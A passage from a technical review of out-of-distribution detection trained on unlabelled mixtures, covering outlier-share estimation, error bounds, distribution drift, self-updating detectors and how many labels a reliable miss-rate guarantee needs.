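If outliers occur everywhere that ID inputs do, estimators based on irreducibility tend to overestimate the ID share and so underestimate π. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes the same bias from scaling the ID density to match the mixture. Underestimating π is dangerous for a miss-rate guarantee because it makes the estimated miss rate too low.

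*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) gives three realistic cases. In the first, a laboratory knows the energy spectrum of a radioactive source and wants to find its share of the radiation measured in the field. Background radiation can cover all the same energies, so no energy belongs to the source alone. In the second, no combination of a customer's characteristics makes a purchase certain. In the third, people with every combination of characteristics underreport a health condition.

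Their remedy is to use labels from part of the input space. At any appearance x that occurs among ID inputs,

1 − π = (fraction of mixture inputs with appearance x that are ID) · p_mix(x)/p_in(x)

Suppose a certain shape is 0.95 times as common in the mixture as among known insects. Irreducibility would suggest that the share of outliers, π, is at least 5%. If an expert examines specimens of that shape and finds that 94.7% are known, then 1 − π is 0.947 × 0.95 = 0.90, so π is 10%. The expert only has to examine specimens of that shape. With a larger region, an upper bound on the ID fraction is enough to reduce the bias or at least not increase it.

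Another option is to assume a form for the density ratio. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) proves that the error in π is then of order 1/√n and approximately normal in large samples. This result depends on the assumed form being correct, which the developer cannot fully check without labelled outliers.

If the ID sample also contains outliers, the share of outliers is unknown in both samples. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues prove that the data determine both shares if the ID sample has a smaller share of outliers than the other sample and neither the ID distribution nor the outlier distribution contains a portion of the other. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) also estimates both shares from two unlabelled samples.

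### Learning without the share

Some tasks don't require π at all. The best ranking of inputs is the same for every positive π, and the ID sample alone is enough to limit false alarms. Menon and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that a developer can also optimise AUROC and the balanced error, which is the average of the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate M. By the mixture identity,

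f + b = (1 − π) + π(f + M)

so the detector with the lowest f + b also has the lowest f + M, whatever π is. The developer can find the best detector by this measure but still cannot tell how good it is.

In the realisable case, Mansouri and Ben-David bound the overall error without knowing π, using the algorithm that accepts the whole ID sample and as little of the mixture as possible. Realisability already rules out the lookalikes in the first river, because no detector can accept a known specimen and flag a foreign one that looks the same.

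In the agnostic case, they prove that no learner can guarantee an overall error below

(larger of π and 1 − π) / (smaller of π and 1 − π)

times the lowest error in H, if H contains at least two different detectors. At π = 10% this factor is 9, and at 1% it is 99. For the proof, suppose every specimen, known or foreign, looks the same, and H contains one detector that accepts this appearance and one that flags it. If π is 10%, accepting is best and has an error of 10%. If π is 90%, flagging is best and also has an error of 10%. The samples are identical in the two cases, so whichever detector the learner picks has an error of 90% in one of them.

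The factor is tight, because minimising f + b achieves it up to sampling error. This follows because the overall error, (1 − π)f + πM, is at most the larger share times (f + M) and at least the smaller share times (f + M). The guarantee is weak, though. If the best detector has an error of 1% at π = 10%, the learner may still have an error of 9%, which is only slightly better than the 10% from accepting every input.

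But the counterexample requires a developer who cannot tell whether π is 10% or 90%, and even a rough estimate helps a great deal. Mansouri and Ben-David also analyse a learner that minimises b + 2(1 − π′)f, where π′ is a guess at π. If the true share is 10% and the guess is 5%, the factor falls from 9 to 1.11. With a guess of 25%, their formula gives a factor of at most 2 for every π up to 50%, so knowing that outliers are a minority is enough. The bound still applies to the overall error rather than the miss rate.

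### The cost of overestimating the share

The threshold algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps its guarantee on missed outliers if the developer replaces the true outlier share π with an upper bound π′. The algorithm then estimates the miss rate as a − (a − b)/π′, where a is the share of ID inputs the detector accepts and b is the share of the mixture it accepts. Raising π′ does not lower this estimate if a ≥ b, which holds for any reasonable detector. The algorithm therefore tends to overestimate the miss rate and choose a stricter threshold.

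Liu and colleagues tested this on six UCI datasets with π at 10%, 20% and 40%. They overstated π by 0.2 to 1 percentage points. The detection rate rose by 0.01 to 0.05, but the false-alarm rate rose by 0.01 to 0.336.

Such a small error can cause many false alarms even with a perfect score function. If π is 10% and the developer assumes 11%, then 9.1% of the inputs that the algorithm in effect treats as outliers are ID. Flagging all the real outliers therefore still leaves an apparent miss rate of 9.1%. To reduce this to 5%, the algorithm has to flag 45% of all ID inputs. At π = 40%, the same one-point error would cause no false alarms, because only 2.4% of the supposed outliers would be ID, which is already below 5%.

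Liu and colleagues hoped someone would find a method that guarantees a tight upper bound on π. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies that such a method must either assume something about the distributions or use evidence beyond the two samples.

### How many labels a useful bound takes

Liu and colleagues suggest getting a value of π from knowledge of the field, earlier data or inspection of a sample. An earlier survey of the river helps only if the share has not changed since. Knowing an anchor set can still leave the estimate of π imprecise. If the anchor shape covers 30% of known insects and π is 10%, 10,000 ID specimens and 10,000 from the mixture determine π to within about four percentage points. Labelling 220 random specimens from the mixture would be just as accurate.

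Labelling a random subset requires no assumption about what outliers look like, as long as the expert can identify them. If the expert examines 59 random specimens and finds none foreign, π is below 5% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 specimens. In the next table, exactly a tenth of the labelled specimens are foreign, and the true π is also 10%. The table gives the exact binomial upper limit on π at 95% confidence, and the false-alarm rate that a perfect score function would have if the developer used this limit with a target miss rate of 5%.

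| Labelled specimens | Foreign specimens found | Upper limit on π | False alarms with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16.4% | 87% |
| 500 | 50 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11.7% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10.7% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.5% | 0% |

Making the bound on π tight enough therefore takes about 10,000 labels. By then the expert has identified about 1,000 outliers, more than the 738 needed to measure the miss rate directly to within five points. A developer who can obtain that many labels should use the identified outliers to set the threshold and skip the subtraction.

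A few hundred labels are still useful when a rough bound is enough. With 500 labels and an upper limit of 12.5% on π, the rule in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* for capping false alarms at 5% lets the detector flag 4.4% of the mixture, before the margin for sampling error. Knowing that π is exactly 10% would raise that share only to 4.5%.

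## Whether future outliers must resemble the sampled ones

To bound future misses from a mixture, a developer must assume that future outliers will have the same distribution as those in the mixture, even if the developer knows the outlier share π exactly. The developer must also assume that ID inputs have the same distribution in the clean sample, the mixture and later use. Conformal limits on false alarms need no assumption about outliers, but they do not bound misses.

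### Where the proofs use the assumption

The mixture identity gives the miss rate as M = (b − (1 − π)a)/π, where a and b are the fractions of ID inputs and of the mixture that the detector accepts. The assumption enters in three places:

- The formula needs the acceptance rate for the ID inputs in the mixture, but the developer measures a on the clean sample.
- M is the miss rate for the outliers in the mixture, and it applies to future outliers only if they have the same distribution.
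- The false-alarm rate, 1 − a, applies to future ID inputs only if the ID distribution has not changed.

SAL's theorem also assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Du and colleagues define the mixture as a combination of an ID distribution and an outlier distribution, then bound the trained detector's risk on those same two distributions, so only the share of outliers may change.

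Future outliers can differ from the sampled ones even when the distribution is fixed. A river may contain hundreds of rare foreign species, most of them missing from any sample. The guarantee still covers these species because it averages over all outliers in proportion to how often they occur. A classical estimate by Good and Turing puts the share of outliers from missing species at roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of identified outliers. If 200 outliers include 12 species seen only once, about 6% of future outliers will belong to species absent from the sample.

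The guarantee fails when new species arrive or rare ones become common. If new kinds make up a fraction s of future outliers and the rest follow the same distribution as before, the miss rate can be as high as (1 − s)M + s. For M = 5%, this maximum is 14.5% when s = 10% and 52.5% when s = 50%. More specimens from the old river make the estimate of M more precise but do not reduce s. Similarly, more substitutes from one source do not reduce their shift error.

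Liu and colleagues accept that a guarantee of this kind makes no sense against an adversary. A fraudster who finds out which transactions a bank flags can switch to others, so future outliers need not resemble the ones that determined the threshold. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vishnu Bindu Balachandran simulated an attack by moving each outlier part of the way towards the nearest ID input in a network's feature space. The detection rate fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when outliers moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. The average false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 5.8% to 4.5%, so the limit on false alarms held even when the detector missed almost every outlier. The simulation changed the features directly. A real attacker would have a harder task, because they would have to find inputs that produce those features.

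### SAL on unseen and near outliers

Du and colleagues tested SAL and WOODS on outliers from sources absent from the mixture. They used CIFAR-10 as ID data and a varied collection of random images as the outliers in the mixture, with π = 10%. The next table compares the resulting FPR95 with that of their main experiment, where the mixture and the test used the same outlier dataset.

| Test outliers | SAL, same source | SAL, unseen source | WOODS, same source | WOODS, unseen source |
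|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.02% | 4.94% | 0.15% | 5.70% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 2.57% | 14.76% | 12.49% | 19.14% |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 0.07% | 2.73% | 0.22% | 1.31% |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN-Resize) | 0.01% | 3.46% | 0.03% | 4.13% |
| Textures | 0.90% | 11.60% | 5.95% | 17.92% |
| Average | 0.71% | 7.50% | 3.77% | 9.64% |

SAL's average miss rate is about ten times as high for outliers from unseen sources as for those from sampled sources, and most of its relative advantage over WOODS disappears. Part of the increase may come from shorter training, since SAL trained for 100 epochs in the same-source tests and only 50 in the unseen-source tests.

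Both methods still catch most unseen outliers, which is more than the theory guarantees. SAL's theorem covers only new images from the random collection. SAL missed 10.20% of those, and it missed a smaller share on three of the five unseen datasets. Outliers are therefore not hard to detect merely because they differ from the sampled ones. House numbers, for example, look so unlike CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles that a detector can flag them after training on quite different outliers.

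A small change in how outlier images are prepared can affect detection more than a change of subject. Du and colleagues also tested SAL with CIFAR-100 as ID data and two versions of Tiny ImageNet as outliers, one with cropped photographs and one with shrunken ones. SAL missed 43.11% of the shrunken images when the mixture contained cropped ones, and 19.30% of the cropped images when it contained shrunken ones. The best earlier method in the comparison missed 57.52% and 29.48%, respectively.

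Outliers that resemble the ID data cause misses even when their distribution stays fixed. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers in both the mixture and the test, FPR95 was 24.51% for SAL and 38.92% for WOODS. SAL missed a far larger fraction of these outliers than of the unseen ones in the table. Unseen outliers are still more dangerous for a developer, because a sample from the mixture can't reveal misses among outliers that have yet to appear. A large enough labelled sample would reveal that SAL misses about a quarter of the CIFAR-100 outliers.

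### An ID sample that does not match the mixture

The mixture identity multiplies any error in a by (1 − π)/π. When the mixture's ID inputs look stranger than the clean ones, the detector accepts a smaller fraction of them than a, so the estimated miss rate is too low.

Learning a detector from mismatched samples also takes more data. If the clean sample contains inputs that never occur in the mixture, the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

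Mansouri and Ben-David derive that exponential bound from a simpler one for a finite number N of possible inputs. They construct a set H for which every learner fails in some case unless the two samples together contain at least

√( 2N(1 − 2(2ε + δ))/3 ) − 2

inputs. For ε = δ = 0.05 this is about 0.68√N. It holds even if H contains a perfect detector and at least half of the mixture is ID. The square root probably reflects the birthday problem. With far fewer than √N draws from N equally likely inputs, hardly any input appears twice, so the learner cannot match clean specimens with river specimens. There are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR images, for which the bound exceeds 10^3698.

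Separation between known and foreign inputs reduces the number of inputs required, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If each input consists of p measurements between 0 and 1, and known and foreign inputs are at least 1/λ apart, (1 + λ)^p replaces N. For a distance of 0.25, the lower bound is about 2,100 inputs with ten measurements and 6.7 million with 20. Mansouri and Ben-David's algorithm, which divides the space into boxes, needs far more inputs for its guarantee. With ten measurements and the same distance, it uses about 10¹⁴ boxes, and the mixture has to reach nearly all boxes where ID inputs are common. The true requirement could be anywhere between the lower bound and what the algorithm needs. The clean sample can stay small, of order d/(r²ε), where r again measures how badly it underrepresents some ID inputs.

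Those results require a perfect detector in H. Without one, but with a known π, Mansouri and Ben-David bound the overall error for any clean sample at all, however unlike the mixture's ID inputs. If H contains a detector that accepts everything, the mismatch adds

4(1 − π) × 2 × (largest difference in probability)

to the bound, where the difference is between the clean and the true ID distribution, over regions on which two detectors in H disagree. At π = 10%, a difference of one percentage point in a single region adds 7.2 points to the bound on the overall error. Dividing by π turns this into 72 points on the miss rate, so even a slight mismatch makes the bound nearly useless for rare outliers.

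Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) study the opposite problem, where the ID sample is right but the unlabelled data come from a different distribution than future inputs. A developer with fresh ID data and an old mixture faces this problem. According to Mansouri and Ben-David, that work covers sample sizes and computing time and doesn't require the learner to know π, but it requires the unlabelled data to have a smooth distribution. Some such condition is unavoidable, because an old mixture without outliers would leave the developer with only the ID sample.

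### How far false-alarm rates drift

Balachandran's experiments on 96 combinations of networks and datasets, covering images, text and scanned documents, give some idea of how large a mismatch in the ID data can be. With thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, detectors calibrated on training data averaged 19.4%, or 1.94 times the nominal level. This ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 across families of networks. Calibration on held-out test data gave a rate of 10.0%.

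A mismatch of this size would make the miss rate estimated from the mixture identity badly wrong. The developer would take a to be 0.90, but the detector accepts only 0.806 of the ID inputs in the mixture. At π = 10%, the estimated miss rate would be about 85 percentage points too low, so a detector that misses 90% of outliers would appear to miss 5%.

Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between training and test data, but for many of these datasets it more likely comes from reusing training data. CIFAR's training and test images are random parts of the same collection, so their distribution did not change. However, some of the networks had trained on the training images, and Balachandran had also used training data to rescale the features. If training inputs therefore score as more familiar than fresh ones, the figure of 1.94 mainly reflects this reuse and is weak evidence of how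 fast data changes after deployment.

### Letting the detector update itself

Updating a detector on the unlabelled inputs it receives, so that it adapts as they change over time, can make it much worse. Some detectors keep a dictionary of suspected outliers, add the inputs that seem most likely to be outliers from each batch, and give new inputs higher outlier scores if they resemble the dictionary entries. When outliers arrived in bursts and π was at most 10%, updating lowered AUROC by 0.163 on average in Balachandran's main experiments and by 0.114 in a repetition. More than 90% of the dictionary entries were ID inputs.

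The detector adds a fixed fraction of every batch to its dictionary, so a batch without outliers adds only in-distribution (ID) inputs. Similar ID inputs then look more suspicious, and the detector is more likely to add them later. Over 4.3 million additions, the fraction that were wrongly added ID inputs was close to 0.048 + 0.947ρ, where ρ is the fraction of such inputs already in the dictionary. ρ settles where the two fractions are equal, at 0.048/(1 − 0.947), or about 91%.

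Judging each candidate against a fixed ID sample rather than the dictionary breaks the cycle. In the main experiments, this kept wrong entries to 11.1% or less. But the detector caught no more outliers with the clean dictionary than without one, so the safeguard prevents harm without helping the detector adapt to change.

### Drift and outliers can look the same

Balachandran also proves a limit for every method that adapts without labels, by comparing two scenarios. Let c be the highest false-alarm rate the user accepts, and let the tail be the most suspicious fraction c of the old ID inputs.

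- In world A there are no outliers, but the ID data have drifted. A fraction π of the inputs now come from the tail's distribution, and the rest follow the old ID distribution.
- In world B the ID data have not changed, but a fraction π of the inputs are outliers that happen to look exactly like the tail.

The old ID sample and the new unlabelled stream have the same distributions in both worlds. Any method without labels therefore behaves the same way in both, however much data it has. The proof needs only a few more steps:

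1. Suppose the method flags a fraction t of inputs with the tail's distribution. In world B, t is the detection rate.
2. Tail-like inputs make up a fraction π + (1 − π)c of the stream, because a fraction c of the inputs with the old ID distribution also belong to the tail. The method therefore flags at least t(π + (1 − π)c) of the stream.
3. In world A every alarm is false, so this fraction must not exceed c.

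Hence

t ≤ c / (π + c(1 − π))

For c = 0.10 and π = 0.05, the limit is 0.10/0.145, or 0.69. With labels, a developer in world B could flag the whole tail and catch every outlier at a false-alarm rate of exactly c.

The proof is correct, and it is not confined to thresholds on a score. Step 2 works for any rule that decides which inputs to flag, including a random one. The next table gives the highest detection rate for other values:

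| Permitted false-alarm rate c | π = 1% | π = 5% | π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

Unlike most difficulties with mixtures, this one gets worse as outliers become more common, because a larger group of strange inputs would mean a larger drift in world A. Strict limits on false alarms also make it worse.

The theorem describes the worst case. In practice, outliers seldom have exactly the same distribution as the ID tail, so a method may well exceed these detection rates on a benchmark. But it cannot exceed them in world B and also stay within the false-alarm limit in world A. This constraint on detection no longer applies if the developer knows that the ID data have not drifted, or knows the true value of π, because either fact rules out one of the worlds.

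### Recalibrating without labels

Balachandran's remedy for drift is to set the threshold on recent unlabelled inputs, using the rule described earlier. The detector may flag at most a fraction c(1 − π_up) of the mixture, less a margin for sampling error, where π_up is an upper bound on the outlier share. The rule does not use the old ID sample, so it tolerates any drift before the recent inputs arrived.

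A developer without a valid π_up can estimate one. The first step is to compute a conformal p-value for each recent input against the old ID sample. Without drift, about half of the ID inputs have p-values above ½, and most outliers should have smaller ones. The estimate is therefore

π̂ = 1 − 2 × (fraction of recent p-values above ½)

plus a margin for sampling error. If the ID data have drifted towards stranger inputs, fewer than half of their p-values exceed ½ and π̂ is too high, which is the safe direction. Outliers that look typical make it too low. Let D be the amount by which the fraction of ID p-values above ½ falls short of one half, and let L be the fraction of outliers with p-values above ½. The estimate is safe if

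(1 − π)D ≥ πL

For example, if drift leaves only 45% of ID p-values above ½ and π is 10%, the condition allows up to 45% of outliers to look typical. Without drift, it allows none. A developer cannot check the condition without labels.

A violation does little harm when outliers are rare. Apart from sampling error, the detector flags at most a fraction c of the stream, so the false-alarm rate is at most c/(1 − π). When c and π are both 10%, this bound is 11.1%.

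Contrary to a closing remark in the paper, the condition also holds in both worlds of the impossibility theorem, because the outliers lie in the tail, so their p-values are small and L is zero. With c = 10% and π = 5%, the rule flags 9.5% of the stream and catches 66% of the outliers in world B, just below the limit of 69%.

Balachandran tested the rule in 1,695 simulated cases where the old calibration caused at least 1.2 times the permitted false alarms. With the rule, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, below the permitted 10%. This caution also reduced detection, with a median rate about two thirds of that of a threshold set on held-out ID data.

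### Labelling a few chosen inputs

Labels can distinguish drift from outliers, and a few may be enough. In the example with c = 10% and π = 5%, outliers make up 34% of the tail in world B and none of it in world A. If an expert examines eight random inputs from the tail, the probability of finding no outlier in world B is 0.66⁸, or less than 4%. Real changes may combine drift and outliers, and separating the two would take more labels, but examining suspicious inputs is an efficient way to start.

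Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a training method. They score the inputs in a mixture with SAL's gradient filter and ask a person to label some of them, either with a known class or as outliers. They add inputs from known classes that appear in an unfamiliar form, such as noisy photographs, to the classifier's training data, and use the marked outliers to train a detector.

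In their main test the mixture contained 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% noisy ones and 10% textures. Two methods that used the mixture without labels, WOODS and SCONE, had an FPR95 of 39.1% and 37.2%. The results with labels were:

| Number of labels | Which inputs the person labelled | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Those closest to the filter's threshold | 41.7% |
| 100 | Half closest to the threshold, half most suspicious | 36.2% |
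| 100 | The most suspicious | 22.2% |
| 500 | The most suspicious | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | A random selection | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | The most suspicious | 4.9% |
| 2,000 | The most suspicious | 3.6% |

The choice of which inputs to label mattered most when there were few labels. The 100 most suspicious inputs included 43 outliers, while the 100 closest to the threshold included only six. With 1,000 labels, even a random selection worked well.

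These figures do not measure how well the detector handles drift in the ID data. Bai and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images pass, and they used no noisy images as ID examples when training the detector. The detector could therefore flag many noisy images without affecting FPR95. The test outliers also came from the same dataset as those in the mixture.

Their theorem does not provide the missing guarantee either, because it bounds the classifier's error on ID inputs in an unfamiliar form, not the detector's miss rate. One term depends on how much the gradients of the labelled unfamiliar inputs differ from those of the original ID data, which gives some justification for filtering by gradients. But the version in the main text also adds twice the largest possible loss, which makes the bound uninformative because no risk can exceed the largest possible loss.

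A developer also cannot use the chosen inputs directly to measure the miss rate. The most suspicious outliers are the easiest to catch, so the miss rate among them will be lower than the overall rate. For a valid estimate, the developer can either label a random sample of the mixture or select each input with a known probability above zero and weight its label by one divided by that probability. The second method allows more labels for suspicious inputs without biasing the estimate, although very large weights make the estimate less precise.

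### What would settle how often distributions stay fixed

The experiments so far cannot settle whether future outliers must resemble the sampled ones, because the researchers themselves chose how the data changed. Du and colleagues picked the datasets, Bai and colleagues added artificial noise, and Balachandran mixed benchmark data into simulated streams. The evidence has to come from detectors in use over months or years.

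Unlabelled data can give early warning that the inputs have changed. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to recognise inputs from a shifted distribution, using only a clean sample and an unlabelled mixture. They recall that if original and shifted inputs are equally common, no classifier can have an error below ½(1 − V), where V is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same region. If V is 0.1, the error is at least 45%, so no classifier can sort individual inputs much better than chance. A change in the data as a whole is much easier to detect. With 10,000 inputs from each period, a difference of ten percentage points in the share that fall in a known region is easy to detect. But by the two-world theorem, such a difference could be drift,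 outliers or both.

Repeated random samples with membership labels would answer the question. With 876 labelled outliers from each of two periods, Hoeffding's inequality gives both miss rates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence overall. A measured difference of more than ten points would then show that the true miss rate had changed. At π = 10%, an expert would have to label about 8,800 random inputs per period to find that many outliers, and at π = 1% about 88,000. The same labels would show whether the false-alarm rate had changed. If the expert also identified each outlier's species, the developer could count those from species that were absent or rare earlier. This would matter even if the miss rate stayed the same, since a fixed detector may happen to flag a new species that a retrained one would miss.

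One detector's record would be weak evidence about others, so the study would need many deployments. If the miss rate stayed within the promised bound in all 59 randomly chosen deployments, one could conclude with 95% confidence that it does so in at least 95% of deployments of that type. Random selection matters because developers whose detectors failed may be less willing to publish their records.
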